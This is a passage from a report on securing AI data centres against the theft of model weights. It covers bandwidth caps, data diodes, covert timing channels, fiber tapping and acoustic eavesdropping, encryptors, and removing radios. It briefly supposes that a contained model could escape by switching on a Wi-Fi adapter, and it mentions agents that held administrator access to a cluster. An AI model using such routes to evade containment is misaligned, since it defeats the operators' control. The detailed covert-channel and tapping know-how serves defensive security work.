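The cap protects model weights much better than it protects research code, as the last column of the table shows. At a rate that would take 25 years to transfer a terabyte of weights, ten megabytes of code, which is a lot of research code, would leave in 2.2 hours. Stretching that to a year would mean lowering the cap to about 2.5 bits per second, or one character every three seconds, which would make the enclave useless for research.

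Rinberg and colleagues tested how much help could pass through an even smaller channel. A weak model tried to solve a problem, sent a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about its approach, and received ten bits in reply. On the easier tests, the weak model then solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed before and that a stronger model could solve. On the harder tests, it solved 7 to 38 percent of them.

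In the control experiment, the weak model answered its own questions and did almost as well on many of the tests. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 19 percent with its own answers and 23 percent with the stronger model's. On a set of algebra problems, it did slightly better with its own. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra attempts. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that ten bits can carry much knowledge, although a few thousand bits are enough for a few sentences describing a research idea.

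The cap also does little to protect ideas. In the draft architecture, researchers' code, notes and results are mostly in the wider network, so a spy there can copy them without crossing an enclave's boundary, where the cap applies. The outer air gap stops the spy from sending them over the internet, but a person can still remember an idea and walk out with it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about algorithmic insights, which can leak through conversations or a visible screen, and which employees may accidentally reveal in a conference talk. The experts they consulted rated approaching people and exploiting weaknesses in the company's own staff and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. A limit on network traffic doesn't address any of these routes.

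Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead build their defenses around compartmentalization, giving each person and system only the information they need. A team that designs one component of a training method might never see how the others work. At the upper levels, they add isolated and shielded facilities and restrict researchers' travel and communication. They expect these rules to reduce productivity more than protecting weights does, because research depends on sharing ideas.

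They also give insights a five-level scale separate from the one for weights. A company could aim for SL4 for its weights but only the second level for its insights if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights. Protecting insights still depends partly on protecting the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

### Data diodes

A cap limits how much data can leave, while a data diode lets data move in only one direction. In a typical diode, a single optical fiber connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source and the sending side has no detector, so even an intruder who controls both computers can't send anything backward over the fiber.

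Some one-way connections are weaker than this. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) distinguishes equipment that has no transmitter, certified hardware diodes, and ordinary network connections on which software blocks outgoing traffic. Software blocking works only while the software is correct and nobody changes it. The paper is a theoretical argument for an architecture that Srinivasan and Vasu have applied to patent, but this distinction doesn't depend on the rest of their design. It would also help inspectors, who can more easily check that equipment has no transmitter than that software has no flaws.

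The direction of the diode determines what it protects. If it points into an enclave, the enclave can receive data but can't leak anything over that link. It can still receive malicious files, so the company has to screen incoming data. If the diode points outward, the enclave can send logs to a monitoring center and nobody can attack the enclave over that link, but secrets can leave with the logs.

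Diodes are awkward because ordinary network protocols need traffic in both directions. When one computer sends a file to another, the receiver returns acknowledgements, short messages that confirm which pieces have arrived. The sender repeats any missing pieces and slows down if the receiver can't keep up. Across a diode, the sender gets no acknowledgements, so it can't detect whether anything arrived.

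Operators deal with this by placing a server on each side. The server on the sending side accepts the file normally and acknowledges it, then sends it through the diode at a steady pace with extra data for repairing errors. The server on the receiving side checks for gaps and rebuilds the file. If too much is missing to rebuild it, the server can't request another copy, so operators may send important files several times or have a person report problems by another route.

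Even a narrow return link that carries only acknowledgements could leak data. An intruder on the receiving side could claim that a piece of data was missing to signal a one, and confirm its arrival to signal a zero. At a thousand acknowledgements per second, the link would leak one kilobit per second. A terabyte of weights would take more than 250 years to leak, but 10 megabytes of code would take only about 22 hours.

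The timing of acknowledgements can also carry data, even if their content is fixed. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean et al., 2025) describes how a program can send secrets by delaying packets, changing their size or filling unused header fields. To prevent this, it uses a programmable network device that is physically separate from the processors running the untrusted software. The device sends encrypted packets of fixed size at fixed intervals, filling them with dummy data when there is nothing to send, so someone watching the cable sees the same pattern whatever the program does.

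This added only 2.1 to 4.1 percent to the time needed to fine-tune two Llama 3 models, partly because computers in a training run exchange data in a regular pattern. But Lee and colleagues were protecting packets from people who watch the network, not from the computer meant to receive them, which can decrypt an acknowledgement and read the answer in it. To reveal nothing to that computer, every acknowledgement would have to be the same, so none could report missing data.

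An enclave that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so a single diode isn't enough. A company could use one diode for requests and another for answers. Data could still leave through the outgoing diode, so the company would need to cap the amount and check what is sent. But it would know exactly where data can leave, because nothing can leave through the incoming one.

### RAND's design for inference data centers

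RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that run models but don't train them. The design combines strict partitioning, one-way diodes and formally verified protocols to protect model weights, algorithms, and the data processed during inference.

Partitioning divides the facility's computers into separate realms, so that an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically reach the others. The diodes fix the direction in which data moves between realms. Protocols define which messages may cross and how each side must respond to them. In a simple version, one realm might receive requests, another hold the weights and compute answers, and a third release the answers.

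Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a design meets an exact specification. Testing can show that a protocol handled a million messages correctly, but a proof can show that no possible message, however malformed, makes it release something the specification forbids. The proof is only as good as the specification, though. If the specification doesn't mention the timing of messages, for example, the protocol can meet it and still leak information through timing.

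Proofs are practical only for small systems, which explains much of the rest of the design. RAND calls for purpose-built components and as few features as possible, and follows the design from the initial concept down to the circuits. The facilities have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Each change to the software could invalidate a proof, so keeping it fixed makes verification much easier.

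In their March presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices. They started from the losses a data center must avoid, listed the steps needed to run it, and removed every unnecessary step and feature. The resulting design was a special-purpose facility with fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and few people on site. It would run intermittently, so users would have to tolerate delays. They think adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefit.

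RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that their restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. It believes companies could build them now with proven technology. That seems plausible for the separate parts, since diodes and formal verification already exist. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim isn't yet based on experience with a complete facility.

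The design also doesn't solve the problem that Thiergart and colleagues mainly care about. A company that automates AI research changes its software constantly and needs to train models as well as run them, so it couldn't easily use RAND's approach for its experiments. It could use the approach for the small devices that control an enclave's boundary, whose software rarely has to change.

### One enclave, one facility

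Training one model across several data centers is another difficulty, because Thiergart and colleagues require each Weight Enclave to stay within one physical facility. A company can have enclaves at several sites, but it can't connect them directly by network. To move more data between them than the outbound cap allows, it has to use encrypted disks and guard them on the way.

In ordinary distributed training, each site processes different data and calculates corrections to the weights, called gradients. The sites combine their gradients before the next step. Without compression, a set of gradients is about as large as the weights. If the sites had to exchange a terabyte during each ten-second step, they would need a link of 800 gigabits per second. A thief could use the same link to copy the weights in ten seconds, so the company can't have both this kind of training and a useful cap.

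Disks can carry plenty of data. A courier who delivers 100 terabytes once a day moves, on average, more than nine gigabits per second. But ordinary training would stop at every step to wait for the next delivery. Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative alternative, in which sites use reinforcement learning and exchange gradients by disk once a day, so a 90-day run would have only 90 exchanges. They don't report testing whether a frontier model would learn well this way, and they acknowledge that distributed training may prove infeasible under the rule.

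Couriers also bring back a risk that the cap was meant to remove. A few disks can hold all the weights, and the speed of the enclave's network link doesn't limit someone who steals them. The company then depends on encryption, keeping the keys away from the courier, and its rule that two people must approve critical operations on the weights.

A company that follows the rule would therefore have to train its largest models at one site, and the power and space available there would limit their size. This could be a serious disadvantage against competitors who can combine several sites. The rule would help inspectors, however. If they could confirm the cap on a site's outgoing data, it would be much harder for the operator to secretly use that site in a larger training run elsewhere.

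Thiergart and colleagues treat the rule as one of their main open questions. They are unsure whether a long-distance link can withstand a state attacker even with several encryptors in a row, and they say new evidence could change the requirement. Better encryptors would not stop an intruder who controls systems at both ends from sending the weights through a fast encrypted link, and a second enclave with weaker security would give the intruder a place to receive them.

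## Fiber links and the protection of cables

Even a company that moves its bulk data by disk needs cables to connect the racks inside a Weight Enclave, the enclave to the surrounding research network, and one building to the next. A spy who can read the data on a cable may not need to break into the computers at either end.

### Why secure facilities use fiber

An optical fiber is a thin strand of glass that carries data as pulses of light. The light travels along a central core, surrounded by a layer of glass called the cladding that keeps it from escaping. A copper cable carries data as a changing electric current, which gives off weak radio waves that a nearby antenna can sometimes pick up. A radio link is even easier to intercept because anyone in range receives the signal. Zhang, Fang and colleagues write in *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight* (2026) that fiber emits no radio waves, resists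 outside interference and poses fewer side-channel risks than electrical cable.

A copper or other metal cable that runs past a server can also pick up unintended signals from the server's activity and carry them out of the room. Fiber cable made entirely of glass and plastic can pass through a shielded wall without conducting stray electrical signals out. Some fiber cables contain steel armor or copper wire, so the buyer has to check that a cable is metal-free.

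*Protected Distribution Systems (PDS)* (2015), an instruction from the US Committee on National Security Systems, lists fiber among the TEMPEST countermeasures that specialists may add to lines carrying classified data. TEMPEST is the US government name for the study and suppression of emissions that reveal information. Fiber prevents these emissions only along the cable, because the electronics at each end still give off radio waves.

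The same properties make fiber awkward for inspectors, since a metal detector wouldn't find a strand of bare glass. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) is a literature survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that works on AI risk. The survey notes that fiber is less than a millimeter thick and that an operator could hide it inside almost any solid object.

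### How light gets out

An optical fiber keeps its light in only while it is fairly straight, so someone can tap it by bending it tightly. Some of the light then passes through the cladding and out of the side, where a detector can collect it. The rest continues to the receiver, so the link keeps working.

Spurny, Munster and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Layer Components Security Risks in Optical Fiber Infrastructures*, measured how much light a standard telecom fiber loses when bent. The loss rose steeply once the bend radius fell below 14 millimeters, and the fiber broke at 7 millimeters. *Multichannel Hybrid Quantum Cryptography for Submarine Optical Communications* (2025) gives 5 to 10 millimeters as the usual bend radius for a tap, so a spy trying to tap the fiber that Spurny and colleagues tested could have broken it.

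A spy can also insert a splitter, a component that divides the light between two fibers. Spurny and colleagues consider this the major risk because a splitter captures part of every channel in the fiber. Inserting one normally requires cutting the fiber, which interrupts the link, so an operator who investigates every outage may find it.

According to *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (2022), the easiest way to tap a fiber undetected is to bend it with a commercially available clip-on device. The paper also cites a report that an eavesdropping device discovered on Verizon's optical network in 2003 had been installed to learn a mutual fund company's quarterly results before they were published.

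### What line monitoring can detect

Operators usually check a fiber with an optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR), which sends in a short pulse of light and records the faint light that scatters back. Light from farther away returns later, so the operator can work out where along the fiber a fault lies. A break shows up clearly, but a gentle bend is much harder to see because it has no sharp edge.

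In *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (2023), Popp, Sedlmeir and colleagues compared a commercial OTDR with a more sensitive method. They bent fibers so that they lost 1, 5 and 10 percent of their light, inserted splitters, and spliced a short piece of one manufacturer's fiber into another's.

| Change to the fiber | Commercial OTDR | Brillouin method |
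|---|---|---|
| Bend losing 1 to 10 percent of the light | No visible sign | Located to within centimeters, even at 1 percent |
| Splitter diverting 1 percent | No clear sign | Located |
| 6 cm of another manufacturer's fiber | No clear sign | Identified |

The Brillouin method sends light in from both ends of the fiber. If the two beams differ in frequency by the right amount, they create a sound wave in the glass that scatters some of the light back. Popp and colleagues varied both frequencies so that the beams matched only in a stretch about 3 centimeters long, and moved that stretch along the fiber. The response was weaker at a bend. In the spliced-in piece, its frequency shifted by about 10 megahertz because that manufacturer's glass was slightly different. An operator could therefore record a fiber's profile at installation and compare it after each repair to check that nobody has added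 a piece.

These results come from laboratory fibers at most a few meters long. Popp and colleagues expect the method to work over several kilometers, but the operator would need equipment at both ends. *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection and Localization in Optical Fiber* (2026) says it is not fully understood how weak a tap can be and still be detected, and offers a theoretical model as a first step.

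An operator can also monitor the total power that reaches the receiver. This might reveal a tap that diverts 10 percent of the light and that an OTDR misses, but it would not show where the tap is. A 1 percent tap reduces the power by only about 0.04 decibels (dB), where every 10 dB of loss cuts power tenfold. Disturbing a connector can easily change the power by more than that, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch a 1 percent tap would often go off when there was no tap.

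*Multichannel Hybrid Quantum Cryptography* proposes a fiber whose core can carry light in more than one pattern. Its calculations show that a bend tight enough for tapping would shift a measurable amount of light from one pattern to another, and the operator could monitor for that shift at the far end. A company would have to lay new cable to use this fiber. On an ordinary long-distance line, it is safer to assume that a capable spy can read the light and to encrypt the data.

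### Fiber as a microphone

A fiber can also pick up sounds around it, and encryption doesn't prevent this. Distributed acoustic sensing turns a fiber into a long row of vibration sensors. As *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) explains, an instrument sends pulses of light into one end and records the light that returns from tiny imperfections in the glass. Nearby vibrations distort the fiber slightly, which changes the returning light. The technique can detect traffic, construction work, leaking pipes and earthquakes.

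*Machine Learning For Distributed Acoustic Sensors* (2019) gives the example of an instrument that sends 1,000 pulses per second and measures sound every 10 meters along 40 kilometers of fiber. It can pick up frequencies up to 500 hertz (Hz, vibrations per second), half the pulse rate, because it needs at least two measurements per vibration. Telephones traditionally carry speech up to about 3,400 Hz, which would take 6,800 pulses per second. In a simple system, each pulse has to return from the far end before the next one leaves. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so

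maximum length = 200,000 ÷ (2 × 6,800) ≈ 15 kilometers.

That is enough to reach an office from a telecom building in the same city.

Whether the fiber picks up speech also depends on how well the sound reaches the glass. Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks*, stress the mechanical connection between the fiber, its cable and the surroundings. In *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*, Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who has access to one end of a telecom fiber and listens to the room at the other. The fiber alone wasn't sensitive enough to sound in the air, so they added a "Sensory Receptor". They could then recover conversations and tell what people were doing and where in the room they were.

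An attacker would therefore need somebody to place an object in the room, which makes the attack much harder in a facility that searches visitors. But a sweep for hidden radio transmitters might miss the object, because the sound leaves through the fiber. In an AI company, research ideas are most at risk from this attack.

A hidden device inside the facility could also use the fiber as a covert channel by making it vibrate. MIRI notes that commercial instruments can detect vibrations up to 50,000 Hz, and expects that optimized hardware could send megabits per second this way. MIRI extrapolated this estimate from other experiments, including those of Zhang and colleagues, and cites no demonstration at that speed. By the calculation above, a simple instrument could measure such high frequencies only over about a kilometer of fiber.

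Operators can reduce the risk by removing unused fibers and keeping the rest away from meeting rooms and vibrating machines. Ending every outside fiber at the boundary of the secure area also helps, because the listener's light then can't reach the cables inside. Operators can also use acoustic sensing themselves, for example to detect someone digging near a buried cable.

### Signals that a monitor misses

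An additional problem for inspectors is that they may not trust the equipment that sends the light. One fiber can carry many wavelengths at once, each with its own data, so an inspector who reads only the declared wavelength would miss a message on another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) adds that a sender can hide data in the light's polarization (the direction in which its waves vibrate), in its phase, or in the timing of packets. A company that trusts its own staff could face the same problem if a spy tampered with its network equipment before delivery.

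One countermeasure is to convert the light into electricity and back at the boundary. A device that the inspector controls receives the operator's light, reads the ones and zeros, and sends them on with its own laser. The operator's light stops there, so data hidden in extra wavelengths, polarization or phase doesn't get out.

The cost depends on how many fibers cross the boundary. MIRI estimates that a group of racks that only runs finished models would need a handful of fast transceivers, the components that convert between electrical signals and light. Training a large model across several groups would take hundreds of transceivers per group, which MIRI estimates would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of the servers. If that is too expensive, MIRI suggests that inspectors divert a little light from each fiber to a shared sensor and keep the sensor's capabilities secret. This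 requires less equipment, but it relies on the operator fearing getting caught.

Conversion alone doesn't remove messages encoded in packet timing, since a simple converter forwards each packet as it arrives. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose a gateway that, like IOValve, sends packets on a fixed schedule. The gateway also overwrites header fields where a sender could hide data.

Even then, the operator could choose how many packets to send in each period. A link of 100 gigabits per second can carry up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in a 10-millisecond period, so each choice conveys log₂(625,000), or about 19 bits, for a rate of 1.9 kilobits per second. That is too slow to leak a terabyte of weights, but fast enough to leak ten megabytes of research code in about 12 hours. Changing the order of packets from different connections could convey much more, so the gateway would also fix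 the order and the number of packets per connection.

This kind of gateway can secure the fiber against hidden signals, but it doesn't secure the whole link, because a much larger leak remains in the content of the packets. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 AI chips could hide about 40 megabits per second in its models' answers, even if the inspector later checked the answers by recomputing them. At that rate, a terabyte could be sent out in under three days.

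The operator needs to know that the gateway isn't passing secrets to the inspector. The gateway is supposed to send the inspector only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the traffic. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent, so both sides can check. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software but haven't built it, and they call for specialists to attack the design.

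### Protected distribution systems

To guard against taps, an operator can also stop people from reaching the cable unnoticed. A protected distribution system does this with conduit, alarms and regular inspection. The US rules are in CNSS Instruction 7003 (CNSSI 7003). STIG Viewer's *Protected Distribution System (PDS) Construction* (2026), a copy of a US military checklist, still refers to it.

CNSSI 7003 covers unencrypted national security information that passes through an area with weaker protection than the information requires. CNSS emphasizes detecting intruders more than keeping them out. In well-controlled areas, a simple metal or plastic pipe may be enough. Otherwise, the operator must use one of five stronger types of carrier.

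| Carrier | Typical use | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Between secure areas in one building | Steel or iron pipe or ducting with sealed joints, in plain view |
| Buried | Between buildings | At least 1 meter deep, on government property or that of the contractor in charge; normally encased in concrete in medium-threat areas |
| Suspended | Short runs between buildings | At least 5 meters above the ground, lit at night |
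| Alarmed | Places that are hard to inspect | An alarm that detects penetration, with guards able to respond within 15 minutes |
| Continuously viewed | Areas already under constant watch | Observation around the clock |

Much of the work of protecting a cable is inspecting it. For Top Secret data in a medium-threat area, staff must visually check the whole line at four random times every day and do a closer technical inspection four times a year. On a buried line, the daily checks cover the ground within five meters of either side of the cable's path. An alarm replaces the daily checks, but staff must test it every day.

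CNSS also wants staff to compare measurements of the line with earlier ones during technical inspections, if they have the equipment and skills. Popp and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary OTDR wouldn't reveal a carefully made bend in a fiber. Protection therefore depends mainly on the pipe and the people who check it.

CNSS doesn't allow a protected distribution system in an area where nobody controls access. The operator has to encrypt the data there, and CNSS prefers encryption for links between sites in any case. It also recommends against using protected distribution systems in high-threat locations, though a security official can approve exceptions.

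### Protected cable for encrypted traffic

The usual rule for US intelligence facilities allows encrypted traffic to leave through an ordinary cable. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter and requires a protected distribution system for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic between buildings.

Physically protecting a cable that carries encrypted traffic makes sense against an attacker with years to spend. A spy who taps an ordinary cable can record the traffic and keep it until somebody steals the key or finds a flaw in the encryption device. Even without decrypting the traffic, the spy can see how much data passes and when. Between two halls on a guarded campus, the extra conduit and inspections seem a small expense for avoiding these risks.

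The rule works badly over longer distances. A company can't bury a cable all the way to another city on its own property, and the public land in between is the kind of area where CNSS forbids these systems. Thiergart and colleagues describe protected cable for nearby connections and don't allow direct network links between enclaves at different sites. But their network can include a remote office whose researchers send requests to an enclave and receive its answers. The draft should specify whether those answers still count as enclave traffic once they pass into the wider network. If they do, a distant office couldn't receive them over any cable that meets the rule.

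### Two encryptors in series

For links between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two inline network encryptors, one after the other, from different manufacturers. An inline encryptor sits at the edge of a site and encrypts everything leaving through it. The outer device encrypts the inner one's output again, and the receiving site removes the layers in reverse order. A spy who can defeat only one device still gets encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues attribute this approach to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which calls it the "Rule of Two".

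Suppose each device has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker can exploit both devices is 1 in 10,000. In practice, two manufacturers may use the same chip or encryption software, so a single flaw could affect both devices. A company would need to look inside the devices to know how different they are.

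Using two encryptors at each end of a link also makes outages more likely. A secure encryptor has to fail closed, meaning it blocks traffic when it breaks rather than letting it through unencrypted, so the link works only when all four devices do. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the link will be down for about 35 hours a year. Spare devices would reduce the downtime, but Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet worked out how to arrange them.

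Thiergart and colleagues require encryptors certified to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for encryption equipment. Government agencies and their contractors can get devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues prefer these if the government cooperates, and leave open whether the FIPS-certified devices are good enough for SL5. They also want the AI chips inside an enclave to encrypt the data sent between them, so that someone who tapped a cable between racks could not read it.

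### Whether long links can be secured

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several encryptors in series can protect a long-distance link from a state attacker, which is partly why they rely on couriers between enclaves. They still allow encrypted long-distance links in the wider SL5 Network, which carry research code, results and models' answers. If the encryption fails, the cap on outgoing data does little to protect this research.

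Nobody can guard hundreds of kilometers of cable the way CNSS requires, and ordinary monitoring can miss a tap that takes a tenth of the light. The security of a long link therefore depends almost entirely on the encryptors and their keys. The published experiments on tapping don't test either, and a state that could defeat them would have good reason to keep that secret. A company unwilling to take this risk could house its researchers on the same campus as the data center, where it can guard the cable as well as encrypt the traffic.

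## Removing wireless devices

A single radio can break an air gap even if a company guards every cable, because a transmitter inside and a receiver outside are enough to form a connection. The connection also bypasses the cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave, because the cap only limits the enclave's own network link. A cellular modem that uploads 10 megabits per second could send a terabyte of weights in just over nine days.

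### Where the radios are

Many radios arrive inside equipment that the company bought for some other reason.

| Radio | Where it is | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules | Laptops, desktop boards, maintenance panels on some servers | An unplanned bridge to a network outside |
| Wireless keyboards and mice | Desks and server consoles | Eavesdropping on passwords and code |
| Wireless headsets | Desks and meeting rooms | Eavesdropping on calls, or a hidden microphone |
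| Phones and watches | Pockets and wrists | A hidden microphone, often with its own cellular link |
| Building sensors | Doors, lights, pipes and air ducts | A bridge, if the sensors share a network with other computers |
| Cellular modems | Batteries, backup power and cooling equipment | A bridge that bypasses the company's firewalls |

Phones are especially risky because each combines a microphone, a camera, a battery and a link to the outside. A spy who controls an employee's phone can listen to a research meeting without accessing the cluster, and the employee may not know.

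A modem in a backup power unit is a risk even though it usually has no direct access to model weights. Someone who reaches the unit through the modem may be able to cut the power. If the unit also has a network cable for monitoring, the modem could link the monitoring network to the outside. A spy could also use the modem to read the unit's power measurements without tapping the power line.

### What encryption leaves open

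Most modern radios encrypt their traffic, but an eavesdropper can still measure its timing and volume, and can often tell which device is transmitting. A wireless keyboard typically sends a short message for each keystroke, so an eavesdropper may be able to count the characters in a password. Traffic from phones and door sensors can show when a team is working through the night.

Wireless encryption has also been broken or left out entirely. Researchers broke WEP, Wi-Fi's first encryption scheme, in 2001 and found a serious flaw in WPA2, a later replacement, in 2017. In 2016, the security company Bastille reported that wireless keyboards from eight manufacturers sent keystrokes unencrypted. A US military configuration rule, STIG Viewer's *SLEM 5 wireless network adapters must be disabled unless approved and documented* (2026), warns that attackers can read or alter unprotected traffic from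 wireless keyboards, mice and displays, or use it to compromise the computer.

Walls weaken radio signals but don't keep them in. In open space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver that is 20 dB more sensitive can work from ten times as far away. Suppose an ordinary receiver can pick up a headset from 100 meters in the open. A wall that absorbs 10 dB would reduce that to about 32 meters. A spy whose antenna improves reception by 20 dB could pick up the headset through the same wall from about 320 meters, possibly from another building.

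Encryption does not protect against a bridge. If an intruder inside the network connects a computer to a Wi-Fi network that an accomplice runs next door, the accomplice can decrypt whatever the computer sends over it.

### A network entered through its neighbors

Russian hackers used a radio in someone else's building to carry out a break-in that Koessel, Adair and Lancaster (2024) describe in *The Nearest Neighbor Attack*. Their company, Volexity, investigated it for a customer in Washington, D.C. According to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*, the investigation took a month and a half, and the hackers were looking for information on Ukraine.

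The hackers had passwords for the organization's network, and its Wi-Fi didn't require a second proof of identity. They were too far away to connect, so they broke into nearby organizations over the internet. MITRE ATT&CK's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, explains that they looked for computers with both wired and wireless connections. They reached one through its wired connection, enabled its Wi-Fi and used it to log in to the target's network. TechSpot reports that the hackers went through up to three networks before reaching the final target, and that they kept trying after Volexity discovered them. They later returned through the guest Wi-Fi.

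Russian spies previously had to travel to a target to attack its Wi-Fi. In 2018, officials caught some of them in The Hague trying to break into the network of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons with equipment hidden in the trunk of a car. In the Washington case, according to Volexity's report, quoted in SecurityWeek, the operator could be "thousands of miles away" and ran no risk of arrest at the scene.

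The detailed account comes only from Volexity, and MITRE's entry relies on it, so the entry isn't independent confirmation. But the method is believable, because each step uses a stolen password or an ordinary feature of an office computer.

An air-gapped cluster has no Wi-Fi network for hackers to join. But if they got malicious software into the cluster, it could enable an unused Wi-Fi adapter and connect to a neighbor's network. A model trying to get out could do the same if it controlled a computer with an adapter and found a network it could join. How the company turns off its radios therefore matters for containing models as well as preventing theft.

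### Disabling a radio or removing it

The quickest way to disable a radio is to configure the operating system not to use it. A US military rule requires this for wireless adapters on the SUSE Linux Enterprise Micro 5 operating system, unless the adapter has been approved and documented. ATO Pathways' *RHEL 9 wireless network adapters must be disabled* reproduces a similar rule for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. Both rate a violation as medium severity.

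An administrator can use a software setting to turn off the radios on thousands of machines at once, but anyone with administrator rights can reverse it. OpenAI's agents had full administrator access to a research cluster in July 2026, so such a setting would not have stopped them from using any radios on its machines. An update might also turn radios back on by accident. If that happened on one machine in a thousand, a site with 10,000 machines would have ten working radios.

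Disabling the radio in firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine before its operating system loads, is somewhat safer. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't undo the setting, and the company can protect it with a separate password. But an intruder who takes over the controller that administrators use to manage a server remotely may also be able to change the server's firmware settings. An inspector also has to trust the firmware to report correctly whether the radio is off.

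If a technician removes the wireless module, nobody can turn it back on remotely. An attacker would have to bring a new radio into the building, past the guards and searches. Removal is also easier to verify, since an inspector can open the case and compare the board with a photograph of one without the module.

Some devices have the radio built into a chip that the device needs for other work. Removing the antenna weakens the signal, but a receiver in the next room may still pick it up. Buying a model without a radio is better, and a company that orders thousands of servers can require this in the contract. Buyers also need to ask about links other than Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. For example, some video-conferencing systems use ultrasound to send nearby phones the details they need to connect, and this can continue with Wi-Fi turned off.

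### The SL5 rule and personal devices

The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart et al.) bans wireless devices from Red Zones. All equipment there must be hardwired, with its wireless capabilities "physically removed or disabled". The standard also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing, even over a cable. According to the NIST control on which this rule is based, such devices can let someone eavesdrop on conversations.

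The wording leaves unclear whether disabling wireless devices in software is enough. It shouldn't be, at least for machines in a Weight Enclave. An SL5 attacker may well gain administrator rights on some machine and could then switch on a radio that was only disabled in software, which would undo the protection of the enclave's hardware cap. Requiring removal would cost little if the company chose its equipment early.

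The rule requires staff and visitors to leave phones, smartwatches, wireless earbuds and fitness trackers outside the Red Zone. Airplane mode isn't enough because it's a software setting on a device that the company doesn't control. Even a phone with no signal can record a meeting and upload the recording once its owner takes it outside. The draft already requires an access control vestibule (a small space between two interlocking doors) at every Red Zone entrance. The vestibule would be a natural place for lockers and searches.

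Many hearing aids and insulin pumps use Bluetooth, but a company can't simply ask employees to leave them in a locker. It could approve particular models, turn off their wireless functions where that is medically safe, or give the employee work outside the Red Zone. A strict reading of the ban on microphones would also cover wired desk phones, so the company would need another way for people inside to call for help.

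The ban on video conferencing will probably affect daily work more. Researchers in a remote office couldn't video call colleagues at the data center from inside their Red Zones, so they would have to write messages or travel. They might also be tempted to discuss the work on an ordinary call from outside the Red Zone, which would expose it to anyone listening there.

The rule also keeps out the cameras and radio receivers that outside inspectors may want to bring. To allow these instruments in, the company and the inspectors could examine them together and keep them at the site permanently, so that nothing recorded inside leaves without a check.

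### Undeclared radios in power equipment

A company can only remove the radios it knows about. In a May 2025 story republished by TechCentral, Reuters reported that US experts had taken apart power equipment and found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which convert current from panels or batteries into the form the grid uses. Some batteries from several Chinese suppliers also contained undocumented devices, including cellular radios. Reuters' two sources warned that such devices could let someone bypass a utility's firewalls and switch off equipment remotely.

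The two anonymous sources didn't name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters couldn't determine how many products they had examined. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo".

The US Federal Highway Administration nevertheless acted on the reports in August 2025, advising transport authorities to list their inverters, scan them for unexpected transmissions, and disable or remove undocumented radios. TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025) quotes the US transportation department saying that the advisory "summarises public and unclassified reporting", so the advisory isn't independent confirmation of the reports.

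The US Department of Energy's national laboratories later inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documentation. As Groom reported for Reuters in February 2026, the department judged both differences "non-malicious and non-intentional" and found no definitive evidence of deliberately added malicious wireless functions. A likely explanation for such differences, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026), is that the documentation often lists only the communication features that the manufacturer has activated. A Danish trade group ruled out a link between suspicious components found in Denmark and the reports about US inverters.

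The inspection makes widespread sabotage of inverters less likely, but it can't rule out rare cases. If 2 percent of inverters had a hidden radio, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them about 55 percent of the time. The department didn't publish its report, so outsiders can't check how the laboratories chose or examined the devices. The reported findings cover inverters, so they don't settle the separate claim about cellular radios in batteries.

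The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) still repeated the original story on January 29, 2026, nine days after the date on the Department of Energy's report. It cites a 2024 energy department report on batteries as corroboration. The alert's advice is sensible even if nobody hid a radio on purpose. It recommends that railroads treat inverters and battery controllers as networked computers, separate them from other systems, and remove unused communication devices.

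The same advice applies to data centers. Battery storage sites often rely on cellular or satellite links, according to Energy-Storage.news, so a modem in a battery system may be there for ordinary maintenance. A technician should open at least one unit of each model and look for radios, because the manual may not mention a radio that the manufacturer left switched off. Inspecting one unit doesn't show whether someone tampered with others before delivery.

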